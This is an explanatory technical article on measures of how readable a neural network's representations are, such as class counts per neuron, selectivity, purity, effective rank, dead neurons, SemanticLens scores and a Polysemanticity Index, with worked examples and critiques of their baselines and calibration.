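# Classes per neuron, effective rank and dead neurons as measures of how readable a network's representations are

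## The three measures and what they are meant to show

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of numerical steps called layers. People who study trained networks want to know how readable the intermediate numbers are, meaning whether a person could look at them and say what they represent. Three statistics are often used as signs of readability: the number of classes of input to which each neuron responds, the number of dimensions that a layer's activations effectively occupy (the effective rank), and the share of neurons that never fire (dead neurons). All three are quick to compute from a record of the network's activity, but it is unclear whether any of them measures readability or only something that sometimes accompanies it.

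### Layers, neurons and features

A layer receives a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b and puts each resulting number through a fixed function σ:

h = σ(Wx + b)

Each entry of h is the output, or activation, of one neuron. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a ReLU neuron is either inactive or active to some degree. Training adjusts W and b until the network's final outputs fit the examples. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the neurons are in blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes each block as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. W₁ typically maps the incoming vector h to a much larger number of neurons, σ acts on each neuron separately, and W₂ maps the result back to the original width.

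The activation matrix H contains the outputs of one layer of n neurons for N inputs to the network. Each row contains the layer's outputs for one input, and each column contains one neuron's outputs for all N inputs. If the inputs have labels, such as "cat" or "lorry", each label is a class.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not a single neuron stands for it. Examples could be redness, the presence of a dog's snout, or the fact that a text is in French. A stricter definition is hard to find. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three and tentatively favours defining features as the properties to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. Barez and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that a feature's activity must both predict a concept and causally influence it in the network's behaviour,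 though the concept need not have a natural human description.

Each row of H is a point in a space with n axes, one for each neuron. These axes are the neuron basis. Much of the literature treats a feature as a direction in this space, and the layer's activation as a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A feature direction may lie along an axis, so that one neuron carries the feature, or between axes, so that many neurons do.

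In some parts of a network, features have no reason to line up with the axes. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors with which a language model represents words. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that follow, changes what every axis means but leaves the network's computation the same. This substitution does not work in general where a function such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so the axes there have a special standing. The usual term for such a coordinate system is a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues mostly keep the word "neuron" for its axes. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron stands for, though the answer may not be short.

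### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A network would be easier to read if every neuron responded to only one feature. Neurons that do are called monosemantic, and early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 contain some that clearly detect curves. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two examples that Dreyer and colleagues found near the output of ResNet50, another image classifier. One neuron was highly active on lipstick and wild boars. Another fired on clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

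The observation predates the current literature on language models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons, and notes that neuroscientists call a similar idea mixed selectivity. Most writers call a neuron polysemantic if it is strongly active on unrelated inputs. Barez and colleagues also require that intervening on those activations changes the network's behaviour for both concepts, which nobody can establish from an activation matrix alone.

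Superposition is one explanation of such neurons. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, using overlapping directions. A space with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature must overlap with some of the others. This overlap causes interference, which means that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. If each feature is rare, two overlapping ones rarely occur together, and an activation function can cut off the small errors that remain. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in small networks trained on synthetic data, but Barez and colleagues still consider it a hypothesis for large language models.

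*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of superposition from earlier work. The definition has two conditions. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoding procedure must recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. The second condition is needed because directions can overlap so much that the features can't be recovered. A set of features can meet both conditions without outnumbering the dimensions, so the paper counts the recoverable features per dimension separately.

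Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable. Every represented feature must change the activation of at least one neuron, so if there are more features than neurons, some neuron must respond to at least two features. However, a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer with two neurons can represent two features with strengths f₁ and f₂. If each feature has its own axis, neuron 1 outputs f₁ and neuron 2 outputs f₂. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, as in Shi and colleagues' illustration, neuron 1 outputs (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and neuron 2 outputs (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, so a person who examines them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the two features still have directions at right angles in a two-dimensional space, and no information is lost. Adding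 the two outputs and dividing by √2 gives f₁, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives f₂.

Such misalignment is to be expected in a space without a privileged basis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls it surprising where an activation function acts on each neuron, and a ReLU would clip the negative values in the example. But for some tasks, mixing is the natural solution even with such an activation function. The product of two numbers x and y equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and a layer of ReLU neurons can approximate the two squares piece by piece and subtract one from the other. Each neuron then responds to both x and y, though the problem has only two dimensions. One could object that x + y and x − y are the real features here, and that the neurons look polysemantic only because the observer chose x and y. Whether a neuron is polysemantic therefore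 depends on what counts as a feature, and every measure that starts from a list of labels has this difficulty.

A non-linear code also produces the same appearance. For example, a layer might represent the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle in the plane of two neurons' activations. Each neuron would be active to some degree on several days, and neither would stand for a single day. The code is most naturally described as one circular feature, which no single direction captures. Barez and colleagues list several kinds of representation that fit poorly with the idea of features as directions, including algorithmic representations that rely on non-linear transformations.

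Some codes build an object's representation out of parts. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrows examples from the neuroscientist Thorpe in which neurons, each either on or off, represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen objects, so a local code, which gives each object its own neuron, needs sixteen neurons. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. Its "red" neuron fires on all four red objects, so a researcher whose labels were the sixteen objects would find that it responds to four of them, although it represents only the colour red and is easy to understand.

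A dense code needs even fewer neurons. Four are enough, because four on-off values have sixteen combinations, but a single neuron's activity then means little on its own, and a linear readout cannot pick out most colours or shapes. Olah regards this as the maximal case of superposition, because he counts each coloured shape as a feature, so sixteen features share four neurons. Someone who doubts that the sixteen combinations are features would say that the layer holds a compact code without superposition. Measuring the four neurons cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what the word "feature" means.

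Two features can also share a neuron by chance, even when a network has at least as many neurons as features and could give each feature its own dimension. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 study of such networks by Lecomte and colleagues. Random starting weights sometimes pushed several features towards the same neuron, and noise or pressure towards sparse activity then kept them there.

In language models, some apparent polysemanticity arises because a single word can have several meanings. A neuron that fires for "bank" in both its financial and river senses appears to represent two concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that most neurons shared between two senses in this way encode the word's form, not its sense, yet standard metrics count them as evidence of superposition.

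Superposition may well account for a large part of polysemanticity, but Shi and colleagues report that no one has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. Counting the things a neuron responds to therefore gives, at best, evidence about polysemanticity and only indirect evidence about superposition.

### What legibility would require

Legibility is the degree to which a person can correctly say what the parts of a representation stand for and predict when they will be active. Prediction matters because descriptions are easy to produce. People who look at the dozen images on which a neuron is most active often see a common theme. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) in which random directions yielded coherent themes about as often as trained neurons did. A fair test would fix the description first, ask people to predict the neuron's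 activity on new inputs, and compare their success with a baseline.

Barez and colleagues give an imaginary example of a neuron that passes easily, one for the word "blue". It is strongly active whenever the word occurs and close to zero otherwise, and raising or lowering its activation shifts the network's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. This effect on the output goes beyond legibility as defined here, because it concerns whether the network uses the neuron as the description suggests, which only an intervention can show.

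All this work must be repeated for every neuron, and there is far more of it when comparing many networks or following one through training. Research on grokking shows why a shortcut is appealing. In grokking, a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones for a long time, then improves sharply. Explanations often appeal to a reorganisation of the network's internal structure, and Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, tested whether mechanisms that regulate the activity and connections of neurons would promote the change. Nobody can inspect every neuron at every step of such a run, but a program can log a summary measure automatically. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracks the effective rank of a weight matrix (rather than of activations) through training. In the run it plots in detail, the rank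 rises while the network memorises and starts to fall at about the point where test accuracy reaches 95%.

Effective rank and related metrics are easy to log but also easy to misread. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) describes them as routine tools for characterising the solution a network has found, but its audit shows that their value at the moment of generalisation overstates the eventual complexity by a factor of three to five. Measuring at that moment can also reverse the apparent effect of stronger regularisation (the pressure during training towards simpler solutions).

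### The three measures

The class count is the number of labelled classes to which a neuron responds above a stated threshold. Researchers usually take a low average across the layer as a sign that its neurons are monosemantic and easy to label. The effective rank estimates how many dimensions the activation matrix occupies, giving little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Researchers tend to infer from a low value that the network has reached a simple, compressed solution. The share of dead neurons is the fraction whose activation stays at or below a stated cutoff on every input examined. Researchers usually infer from a high share that part of the layer's capacity is unused.

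Class counts and dead-neuron counts depend on the neuron basis. Rotating the axes, as in the two-neuron example above, can change both completely while preserving the information in the layer. Effective rank does not change under rotation, so it cannot show whether features line up with neurons. Only the class count needs labels. None of the three measures involves a person trying to read the representations or an intervention on the network, so inferring legibility from any of them requires a further assumption.

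### A running example

A very small layer will serve to work the measures by hand. It has four neurons, and the researcher examines three inputs, one each of classes A, B and C. Neuron 1 outputs 2 on A and nothing on the other two. Neuron 2 outputs 1 on B and 1 on C. Neuron 3 never fires, and neuron 4 is a copy of neuron 1. The activation matrix has three rows and four columns:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
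|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for B and C are identical, so nothing that reads only this layer can distinguish those two inputs. The table also doesn't show whether neuron 2 is polysemantic. If B is a photograph of a cat and C one of a dog, the neuron may respond to fur, which is a single feature. If B is a lipstick and C a wild boar, the neuron would look polysemantic, like the one in ResNet50.

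## Counting the classes a neuron responds to

A class count starts from an activation matrix whose inputs have labels. For each neuron, a researcher averages the activations over the inputs of each class, chooses a threshold and counts the classes whose average lies above it. The layer's class count is the mean of these counts over its neurons. If m_c is a neuron's average activation on class c and T is the threshold, then for that neuron

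class count = number of classes c with m_c > T

The threshold can be one fixed number for the whole layer or a fraction of each neuron's largest class average. A fixed number can miss neurons with small activations. In the running example, T = 1.5 would give neuron 2 a count of zero, although it is the only neuron that responds to B and C. A fraction adapts to each neuron's scale, but it gives every live neuron a count of at least one, however weak its activations.

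The example matrix has one input per class, so its entries are already the class averages. At a threshold of half each neuron's maximum, the four neurons respond to 1, 2, 0 and 1 classes. The mean is 4/3, or 1.33, over the three live neurons, but 1.0 over all four, because the dead neuron's zero offsets neuron 2's extra class. A layer in which every neuron responds to a single class also has a mean of 1.0, so including the dead neuron makes this layer look monosemantic.

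The mean also depends on small choices in the code. Neuron 3 is dead, so its threshold T, half its maximum, is zero. If the program tests for "at least T" instead of "more than T", neuron 3 passes for all three classes and the mean over all neurons becomes 1.75. Duplicate neurons also affect the result. Without neuron 4, which duplicates neuron 1, the mean over live neurons would be 1.5.

### Measures without a threshold

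A threshold discards information about how far each class lies above or below it. Several measures avoid this by first turning a neuron's class averages into shares of their sum:

p_c = m_c / (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_K)

where K is the number of classes. The Shannon entropy of the shares, S = −Σ p_c ln p_c, is zero if one class has all the activity and ln K if all classes have equal shares. Its exponential, exp(S), can be read as an effective number of classes. A neuron that is equally active on two classes has an effective number of 2. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the effective number is 1.38, whereas a threshold of half the maximum would give a count of 1.

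Leon uses two measures built on these shares, with average absolute activations as the m_c:

specialization = 1 − S / ln K

purity = the largest p_c

Specialization is 0 when a neuron's activity is split equally among the classes and 1 when it all comes from a single class. Purity is also 1 for a single class, but its minimum with K classes is 1/K, and it doesn't depend on how the rest of the activity is divided.

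The class selectivity index compares a neuron's preferred class with the average of the others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, take it from earlier work by Morcos and colleagues and define it as

selectivity = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest + ε)

Here m_max is the largest class average, m_rest is the mean response to the remaining classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero for a dead neuron. The index is differentiable, so they could also train networks to raise or lower it. In their convolutional image classifiers, a unit is a feature map (one filter applied at many positions), and they average its response over positions and then over the images in a class.

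For the running example, the measures are:

| Neuron | Class count | Effective number | Specialization | Purity | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 (dead) | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0 |
| Mean over live neurons | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Mean over all, dead as zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

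Scoring a dead neuron as zero makes the layer look more monosemantic by class count but less monosemantic by specialization, purity and selectivity.

The effect can be large in practice. One of Leon's tasks has two classes, so no live neuron can have a purity below 0.5. Yet the reported mean is 0.096 for a configuration in which 83.3% of the neurons were dead. That is possible only if dead neurons enter the average as zeros. Dividing by the live share, 16.7%, gives a purity of about 0.57 for the live neurons. Another configuration, with 26.8% dead, has a reported purity of 0.557, which the same correction turns into about 0.76. The reported values differ by a factor of nearly six and the corrected ones by a factor of about 1.3. (The correction is approximate, since the table gives averages over several runs.)

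When there are many classes, a neuron can also have a high selectivity index without standing for a single class. If a neuron responds equally to r of K classes and not at all to the others, the index is (K − r)/(K + r − 2), ignoring ε. With 1,000 classes, a neuron that responds to two of them scores 0.998, and one that responds to a hundred still scores 0.82. Leavitt and Morcos point out that a unit with some information about many classes would score low, so a low index doesn't mean that a neuron carries little information.

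### Known features in place of classes

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, could measure responses to features directly because they had generated the features themselves. Their small networks received 512 artificial features squeezed into 64 dimensions, and in the main task had to recover the originals. To score a neuron, they presented each feature alone at unit strength and divided the strongest response by the summed response:

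r = max_j h(F_j) / (δ + Σ_j max(0, h(F_j)))

F_j is the input that contains only feature j, and h is the neuron's activation. The constant δ = 10⁻¹⁰ makes the score zero for a neuron that never fires. Apart from δ and the clipping of negative values, the score is purity with features in place of classes.

They called a neuron monosemantic if r exceeded 0.999, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. The exact cutoff made little difference in one network of 1,024 neurons. Of the 512 features, 503 had one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. The other 4 had neurons with r between 0.9 and 0.999, so lowering the cutoff to 0.9 would have given every feature a monosemantic neuron.

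This ratio is easy to interpret because features are presented one at a time. The training inputs contained eight active features on average, so averaging over ordinary inputs that contain feature j would mix in responses to about eight others. Labelled photographs have the same problem. A picture of a school bus usually also shows a road, so a neuron that responds to roads will have a high average for school buses.

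The mean count over a layer can mislead. Even the most monosemantic networks in Jermyn and colleagues' work still had roughly 64 neurons that responded to a large fraction of the features. Averaging these with the single-feature neurons gives a number that describes neither group, so a histogram of the counts is more informative.

### What chance alone would give

A mean class count of 3 out of 10 may sound selective, but it has no meaning without a baseline. Suppose that a neuron's ten class averages are independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The largest always passes a threshold set at a fraction t of the maximum. Each of the other nine is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the largest, so it passes with probability 1 − t. The expected count is therefore

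1 + (K − 1)(1 − t)

With K = 10, the expected count is 5.5 classes for a threshold of half the maximum and 2.8 for a threshold of 0.8 of the maximum. Changing the threshold alone can therefore halve the count of a neuron with no real preference. With three classes and a threshold of half the maximum, the expected count is 2, the same as neuron 2's count in the running example.

The same ten random averages give an effective number of a little over 8, a mean purity of about 0.19 and a mean selectivity of about 0.34. So a selectivity of 0.3 in a ten-class problem is not evidence that a neuron prefers any class.

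The baseline also depends on the assumed distribution. If the averages come from an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, the expected counts fall to about 2.8 and 1.5 at the same two thresholds. So a low count may only mean that a neuron's averages are skewed.

Shuffling the labels among the inputs and recomputing the count gives a baseline from the network's own activations. If a neuron is active on many inputs and each class is large, the shuffled averages are nearly equal and almost every class passes. A real count well below the shuffled count shows that the neuron's activity depends on the labels. But a neuron that fires on a single input has a count of 1 under any labeling, so its count carries no information about classes. Unlike the uniform calculation, shuffling reveals such cases.

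### Overlap between the top neurons of different classes

Another approach is to find the neurons that are most active for each class. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) ranks neurons by their mean absolute activation on a class and calls the highest-ranked ones salient for it. It treats a neuron as polysemantic if it is salient for more than one class. In the language model GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, which the paper interprets as a high degree of polysemanticity.

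Two sets chosen independently at random would also overlap. If each contains 30% of the neurons, they share 9% of the layer on average, which is 30% of either set. Some researchers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neurons by the number in at least one of the sets. This makes the chance level 0.09/0.51, or about 18%. The observed overlap is well above chance on either definition.

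With more classes, however, almost every neuron counts as polysemantic under this rule. Haider and colleagues also used a dataset of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories. If each category's set were an independent random 30% of the neurons, about 95% of neurons would belong to more than one set.

Shuffled labels are another reasonable baseline, besides independent sets. If the labels were shuffled, each neuron would have nearly the same average for positive and negative reviews, so the top 30% would be nearly the same for both and the overlap would approach 100%. Some neurons have large activations on every input, so they rank highly for both classes whether or not they distinguish them. An overlap of 60% falls between the two baselines, so it is weak evidence that the shared neurons represent two concepts. The "neurons" here are also coordinates of GPT-2's hidden state. No activation function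 acts on each coordinate separately, so there is less reason to expect each one to represent a single feature.

Haider and colleagues found that a neuron can respond to several classes and still help distinguish them. They describe two neurons that were in the top 5% for all four categories in a set of news articles, so both have the same class count. One was active at partly separate levels for the different categories, while the other's levels overlapped completely.

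They tested whether these activation levels matter by setting activations to zero. In GPT-2 on the encyclopedia articles, zeroing the half of the neurons most active for a category cut accuracy by 81 percentage points on that category and by 15 on the others. When they zeroed the same neurons only if their activations fell within the range typical of the category, accuracy fell by 78 points on that category and by 1.5 on the others. Much of the class information was in how active a neuron was, and a single threshold discards that information.

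### Average activity and strongest activity

A class average weights all inputs in the class equally, whereas many descriptions of neurons are based on the few inputs that activate them most. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, using AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 output classes. Their measures included the selectivity index and what they call precision, the largest share of a neuron's 60 most activating images that came from one class.

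They examined 2,239 neurons in the last hidden layer. Of these, 1,487 had a selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision that high. The neuron with the highest selectivity in any hidden layer, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11 measured on its top 100 images. Another neuron in the same layer had a selectivity of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its most activating images was the orangutan. Such small gaps between the top two classes were typical of the layer, whose mean selectivity was 0.848 for the best class and 0.831 for the second best, as expected from the formula for many classes.

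Constructed examples in the same paper show that the measures can disagree in either direction. A neuron that fires on only one image in a class has a selectivity of 1.0. If a neuron is strongly active on every class but slightly more so on one, its selectivity can be as low as 0.06, even though all its top images come from that class.

A neuron can have high precision for a class without being a detector for that class. One neuron in an earlier layer had a precision of 0.98 for monarch butterflies, since 59 of its top 60 images showed them. A researcher looking only at those images would call it a butterfly detector. But there were 1,241 butterfly pictures in total, and 72 of them did not activate the neuron at all. Gale and colleagues conclude that it responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in pictures of monarchs than in others.

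They also counted the classes among each neuron's 100 most activating images. This count was negatively correlated with precision (−0.68) and selectivity (−0.47). Part of the correlation with precision arises because both measures depend on the most activating images.

The result also depends on how many of a neuron's activations a researcher examines. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scores neurons using the image patches that activate them most. Ranking the neurons by scores from 50 patches gave a correlation of 0.21 with the ranking from 10 patches and 0.42 with the ranking from 40. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports an earlier finding that 31% of neurons fired for unrelated concepts in their highest activation range. Manual inspection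 of 128 units over a wider range put the share at about 85%. Examining only the strongest activations can therefore miss most of the polysemanticity, although weak activations may also affect the network less.

Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute values. In *AND* (2024), a study of audio networks, the percentage of neurons classed as polysemantic varied with the threshold and the number of top samples, but the trends stayed the same.

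### The number and grain of the labels

A neuron's class count can't exceed the number of labels in the dataset. The ResNet50 neuron that fires on clock faces, combination locks and tall birds would have a count of 1 in a dataset with clocks but neither of the others. Datasets with few labels can therefore make neurons look more selective than they are. *AND* describes neurons as more explainable on a music dataset with only ten genres, where at one setting no more than 20% of neurons were uninterpretable.

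Finer labels have the opposite effect. The ImageNet photographs on which AlexNet was trained have separate classes for school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses, so a neuron that responds to any bus has a count of 3, even though the classes share a meaning. In language, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that about 57% of the pairs of inputs activating neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word form and did not represent truly different concepts. (That figure covers only inputs containing words with several meanings.)

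The labels may also not match what a neuron represents. In Leon's two-class task, each input is a list of 40 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first three. A neuron that fires whenever the first number is +1 would be easy to describe and useful for the task. But that number alone carries no information about the label, so the neuron would be equally active on both classes. It would have a class count of 2 and the lowest possible purity, 0.5.

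Dividing by ln K does not remove the dependence on the number of labels. Leon's other task has four clusters of inputs, two in each class. A neuron that responded equally to one cluster from each class would have an effective number of 2 whether the labels were the classes or the clusters, but its specialization would be 0 with two labels and 0.5 with four.

Fixed cutoffs on normalised entropy, S / ln K, have the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) classes a unit as polysemantic above 0.70 and monosemantic below 0.30. With ten classes, a unit that responds equally to five of them has a value of 0.699, just below the polysemantic cutoff. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to seven has a value of 0.28 and would count as monosemantic.

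They applied these cutoffs to a model of stock prices, with rising, falling and sideways markets as the three classes. The units came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to represent a layer's activations using a few active units from a much larger set. They calculated each unit's class shares from how often it fired in each class. An earlier version of the work had reported a shift from 251 polysemantic units in an early layer to 66 monosemantic units in the last. They withdrew this result, blaming both the cutoffs and a leak. The model's inputs had included variables that defined the labels, and its training had included an extra task of predicting them.

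With the leak removed, mean normalised entropy was between 0.94 and 0.97 in all six layers, which is equivalent to about 2.8 classes out of 3. The counts based on the old cutoffs were also nearly flat across the layers, which suggests that the original trend came more from the leak than from the cutoffs.

A unit that had nothing to do with the labels would also show nearly equal shares. Roy and colleagues found that a few units in the last layer correlated with an index of financial stress, at up to 0.79, though they caution that these units may just encode the volatility of the inputs. A unit can track something recognisable and still look polysemantic because no label corresponds to it.

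### Negative activations

The formulas so far assume that activations are never negative, which holds for ReLU neurons. Other activation functions, such as GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, can produce negative values. If a neuron's averages on three classes are 2, −1 and −1, their sum is zero and the shares are undefined. Without ε, the selectivity index is 3, outside its usual range of 0 to 1.

Jermyn and colleagues replace negative values in the sum with zero, because an inactive GELU neuron can output them. The example neuron then has a purity of 1, meaning it is perfectly monosemantic. Haider and colleagues instead use absolute values, because a strongly negative activation can also carry information. The neuron's averages become at least 2, 1 and 1. If the activations within each class all have the same sign, the averages are exactly 2, 1 and 1, so the purity is 0.5 and the effective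 number of classes is 2.83.

Haider and colleagues take the absolute value of a neuron's activations before averaging them over a class. This counts a neuron as active on the class even if its positive and negative outputs cancel. For example, a neuron that outputs +1 on half the inputs of a class and −1 on the other half has an average activation of 0, which would make it look silent, but an average absolute activation of 1.

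## Counting concepts instead of classes

Most of the measures in the previous section sort inputs by class, but the features that neurons detect need not match classes. A neuron that detects vertical edges is active on photographs of every class, so it has the highest possible class count even though the feature is simple. A neuron for cutlery, which responds to knives, forks and spoons, can have a count of 3 for the same reason as the bus neuron in the previous section. Such a neuron is faceted, meaning that it responds to several forms of one theme. A class count can also make a neuron look simpler than it is. A neuron that fires only on photographs of oxen has a count of 1, but it might respond to curved horns in some photographs and to palm trees behind the animal in others.

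Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found one feature serving two classes in ResNet50. The network used the same mop-like texture to recognise mops and the Komondor, a dog breed with a white, corded coat. The texture is a single visual feature, even though the two labels are unrelated. A more extensively trained version of the network had a separate concept for the Komondor. That would lower the class count, but it is not obvious that the second network is easier to read.

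Researchers can count a neuron's concepts without labels by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and checking whether they form one group or several. To automate this, they pass the inputs through a second, pretrained network that turns each into a vector, called an embedding. Inputs with similar content tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. For images, a common choice is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

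### Clarity and polysemanticity in SemanticLens

SemanticLens is a system for searching and describing the neurons of a network through such embeddings. For each neuron, it finds the most activating images, crops each one to the part that contributed to the activation, and embeds the crops. It then compares the embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Two of its scores are relevant here:

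clarity = the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of embeddings

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(c₁, c₂)

To obtain c₁ and c₂, a standard clustering algorithm splits the embeddings into two groups, and the program adds up the vectors in each. A sum points in the same direction as an average, so the second score compares the centres of the two groups. Some constructed cases show how the scores behave:

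| Embeddings of the strongest inputs | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| Four identical | 1 | 0 |
| Two identical pairs, 60 degrees apart | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Two identical pairs at right angles | 0.33 | 1 |
| Four, all at right angles to one another | 0 | 1 |
| Forty-nine identical and one at right angles to them | 0.96 | 1 |

The cutlery neuron would probably resemble the second row, because pictures of knives and forks are related but not identical. It would get a moderate score instead of a count of 3. The ox neuron would be closer to the third row, because horns and palm trees look different even when they share a label.

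The last two rows show limits of the polysemanticity score. A neuron whose inputs have no common theme gets the same score as a neuron with two clean meanings, and only the clarity score separates them. The sizes of the groups also have no effect, so one odd image among fifty can give a neuron the maximum score. The measure detects a split but does not count concepts, because three unrelated meanings would score the same as two.

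### Width, dropout and sparsity

Dreyer and colleagues compared the last hidden layers of several pretrained image classifiers. Narrow networks such as ResNet18 had higher polysemanticity, while larger ones such as ResNet101 had more neurons with near-duplicate meanings. They attribute the higher polysemanticity to narrow layers having too few neurons, which makes signals overlap. That fits superposition, but the networks also differ in depth and accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate width. Training also matters, since a more extensively trained ResNet50 had clearer neurons than the ordinary ResNet50.

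They also trained smaller sets of networks in which only one setting changed. Dropout, which here set a random 40% of neurons to zero at each training step, hardly affected two ResNets. In two VGG networks, an older design, it made the neurons clearer but more redundant. Polysemanticity fell noticeably in only one of the four networks, from 84.7% to 78.4%.

A sparsity penalty had a larger effect. It added the average size of the non-zero activations to the quantity that training minimises, which pushes activations towards zero. The scores with and without the penalty, in per cent, were:

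| Network | Clarity without | Clarity with | Polysemanticity without | Polysemanticity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0 | 60.2 | 91.5 | 67.0 |
| ResNet50 | 47.7 | 56.4 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 | 52.1 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.6 | 48.0 | 84.8 | 71.8 |

Clarity rose by about 9 to 15 points in every network, but polysemanticity fell clearly in only two. A neuron's strongest images can thus become more alike on average while its two clusters stay as far apart as before. Dreyer and colleagues treated neurons that contributed almost nothing to any prediction as dead and excluded them from the averages. The penalty may have changed which neurons were excluded, so part of the improvement could come from averaging different neurons.

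Without the penalty, all four networks scored above 80%. Taken literally, these scores mean that the two halves of a typical neuron's strongest images had almost nothing in common, but a few outliers per neuron could produce the same average. The score is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for estimating how many neurons have two meanings.

### The Polysemanticity Index

The Polysemanticity Index (PSI) adds further evidence to the clustering and tries to correct for chance. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* computes it from CLIP embeddings of the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most. The index is a product of three calibrated components:

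PSI = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂

The first component starts from S, which measures how well the patches separate into clusters. For each patch, let a be its mean distance to the other patches in its cluster and b its mean distance to the nearest other cluster. The patch's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), which is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The program tries two to five clusters and keeps the number with the highest average silhouette.

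Q measures how closely the clusters match the class labels. It is the normalised mutual information, 2I/(H₁ + H₂), where I is the information that clusters and classes share and H₁ and H₂ are their entropies. Q is 0 if a patch's cluster gives no information about its class and 1 if clusters and classes coincide.

D measures how clearly the clusters can be named. CLIP embeds both text and images, so the program compares each cluster's centre with 1,602 short text prompts. D is the gap in similarity between the best and second-best matching prompts, averaged over the clusters.

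To calibrate each raw score, the program computes 20 scores on randomised data. It subtracts their mean from the real score and divides the result by their standard deviation to get z. The calibrated score is 1/(1 + e^−z), which is 0.5 at chance level and approaches 1 for scores far above it. A neuron at chance on all three components therefore has a PSI of 0.125.

The paper describes the multiplication as a logical AND, but a component at chance contributes a factor of 0.5 rather than 0. A neuron far above chance on two components and at chance on the third therefore has a PSI of about 0.5, higher than the 0.39 of a neuron moderately above chance on all three (z = 1 for each).

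The calibration of S has a more basic problem. The paper randomises the embeddings by rotating them all together, which preserves every distance. The silhouette depends only on distances, so rotation does not destroy the cluster structure, contrary to the paper's claim. Apart from random variation in the clustering algorithm, the rotated data must give the same score as the original, so Ŝ should be near 0.5 for every neuron. Yet the paper reports that Ŝ alone perfectly separates real neurons in the later of two layers from the null data. Either the program did something other than what the text describes, or the result is an artefact. Shuffling each coordinate independently across the patches would have broken up the clusters.

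PSI also depends partly on the class labels. If the cutlery neuron's patches form separate clusters for knives, forks and spoons, the clusters match the classes and Q is high. The ox neuron's patches all have the same label, so Q is zero with or without shuffling and Q̂ is 0.5. The neuron's PSI therefore cannot exceed 0.5, however different horns and palm trees look. D does not correct this because it compares each cluster with the prompts, not with the other clusters, so two clusters that both match "dog" could each have a wide gap.

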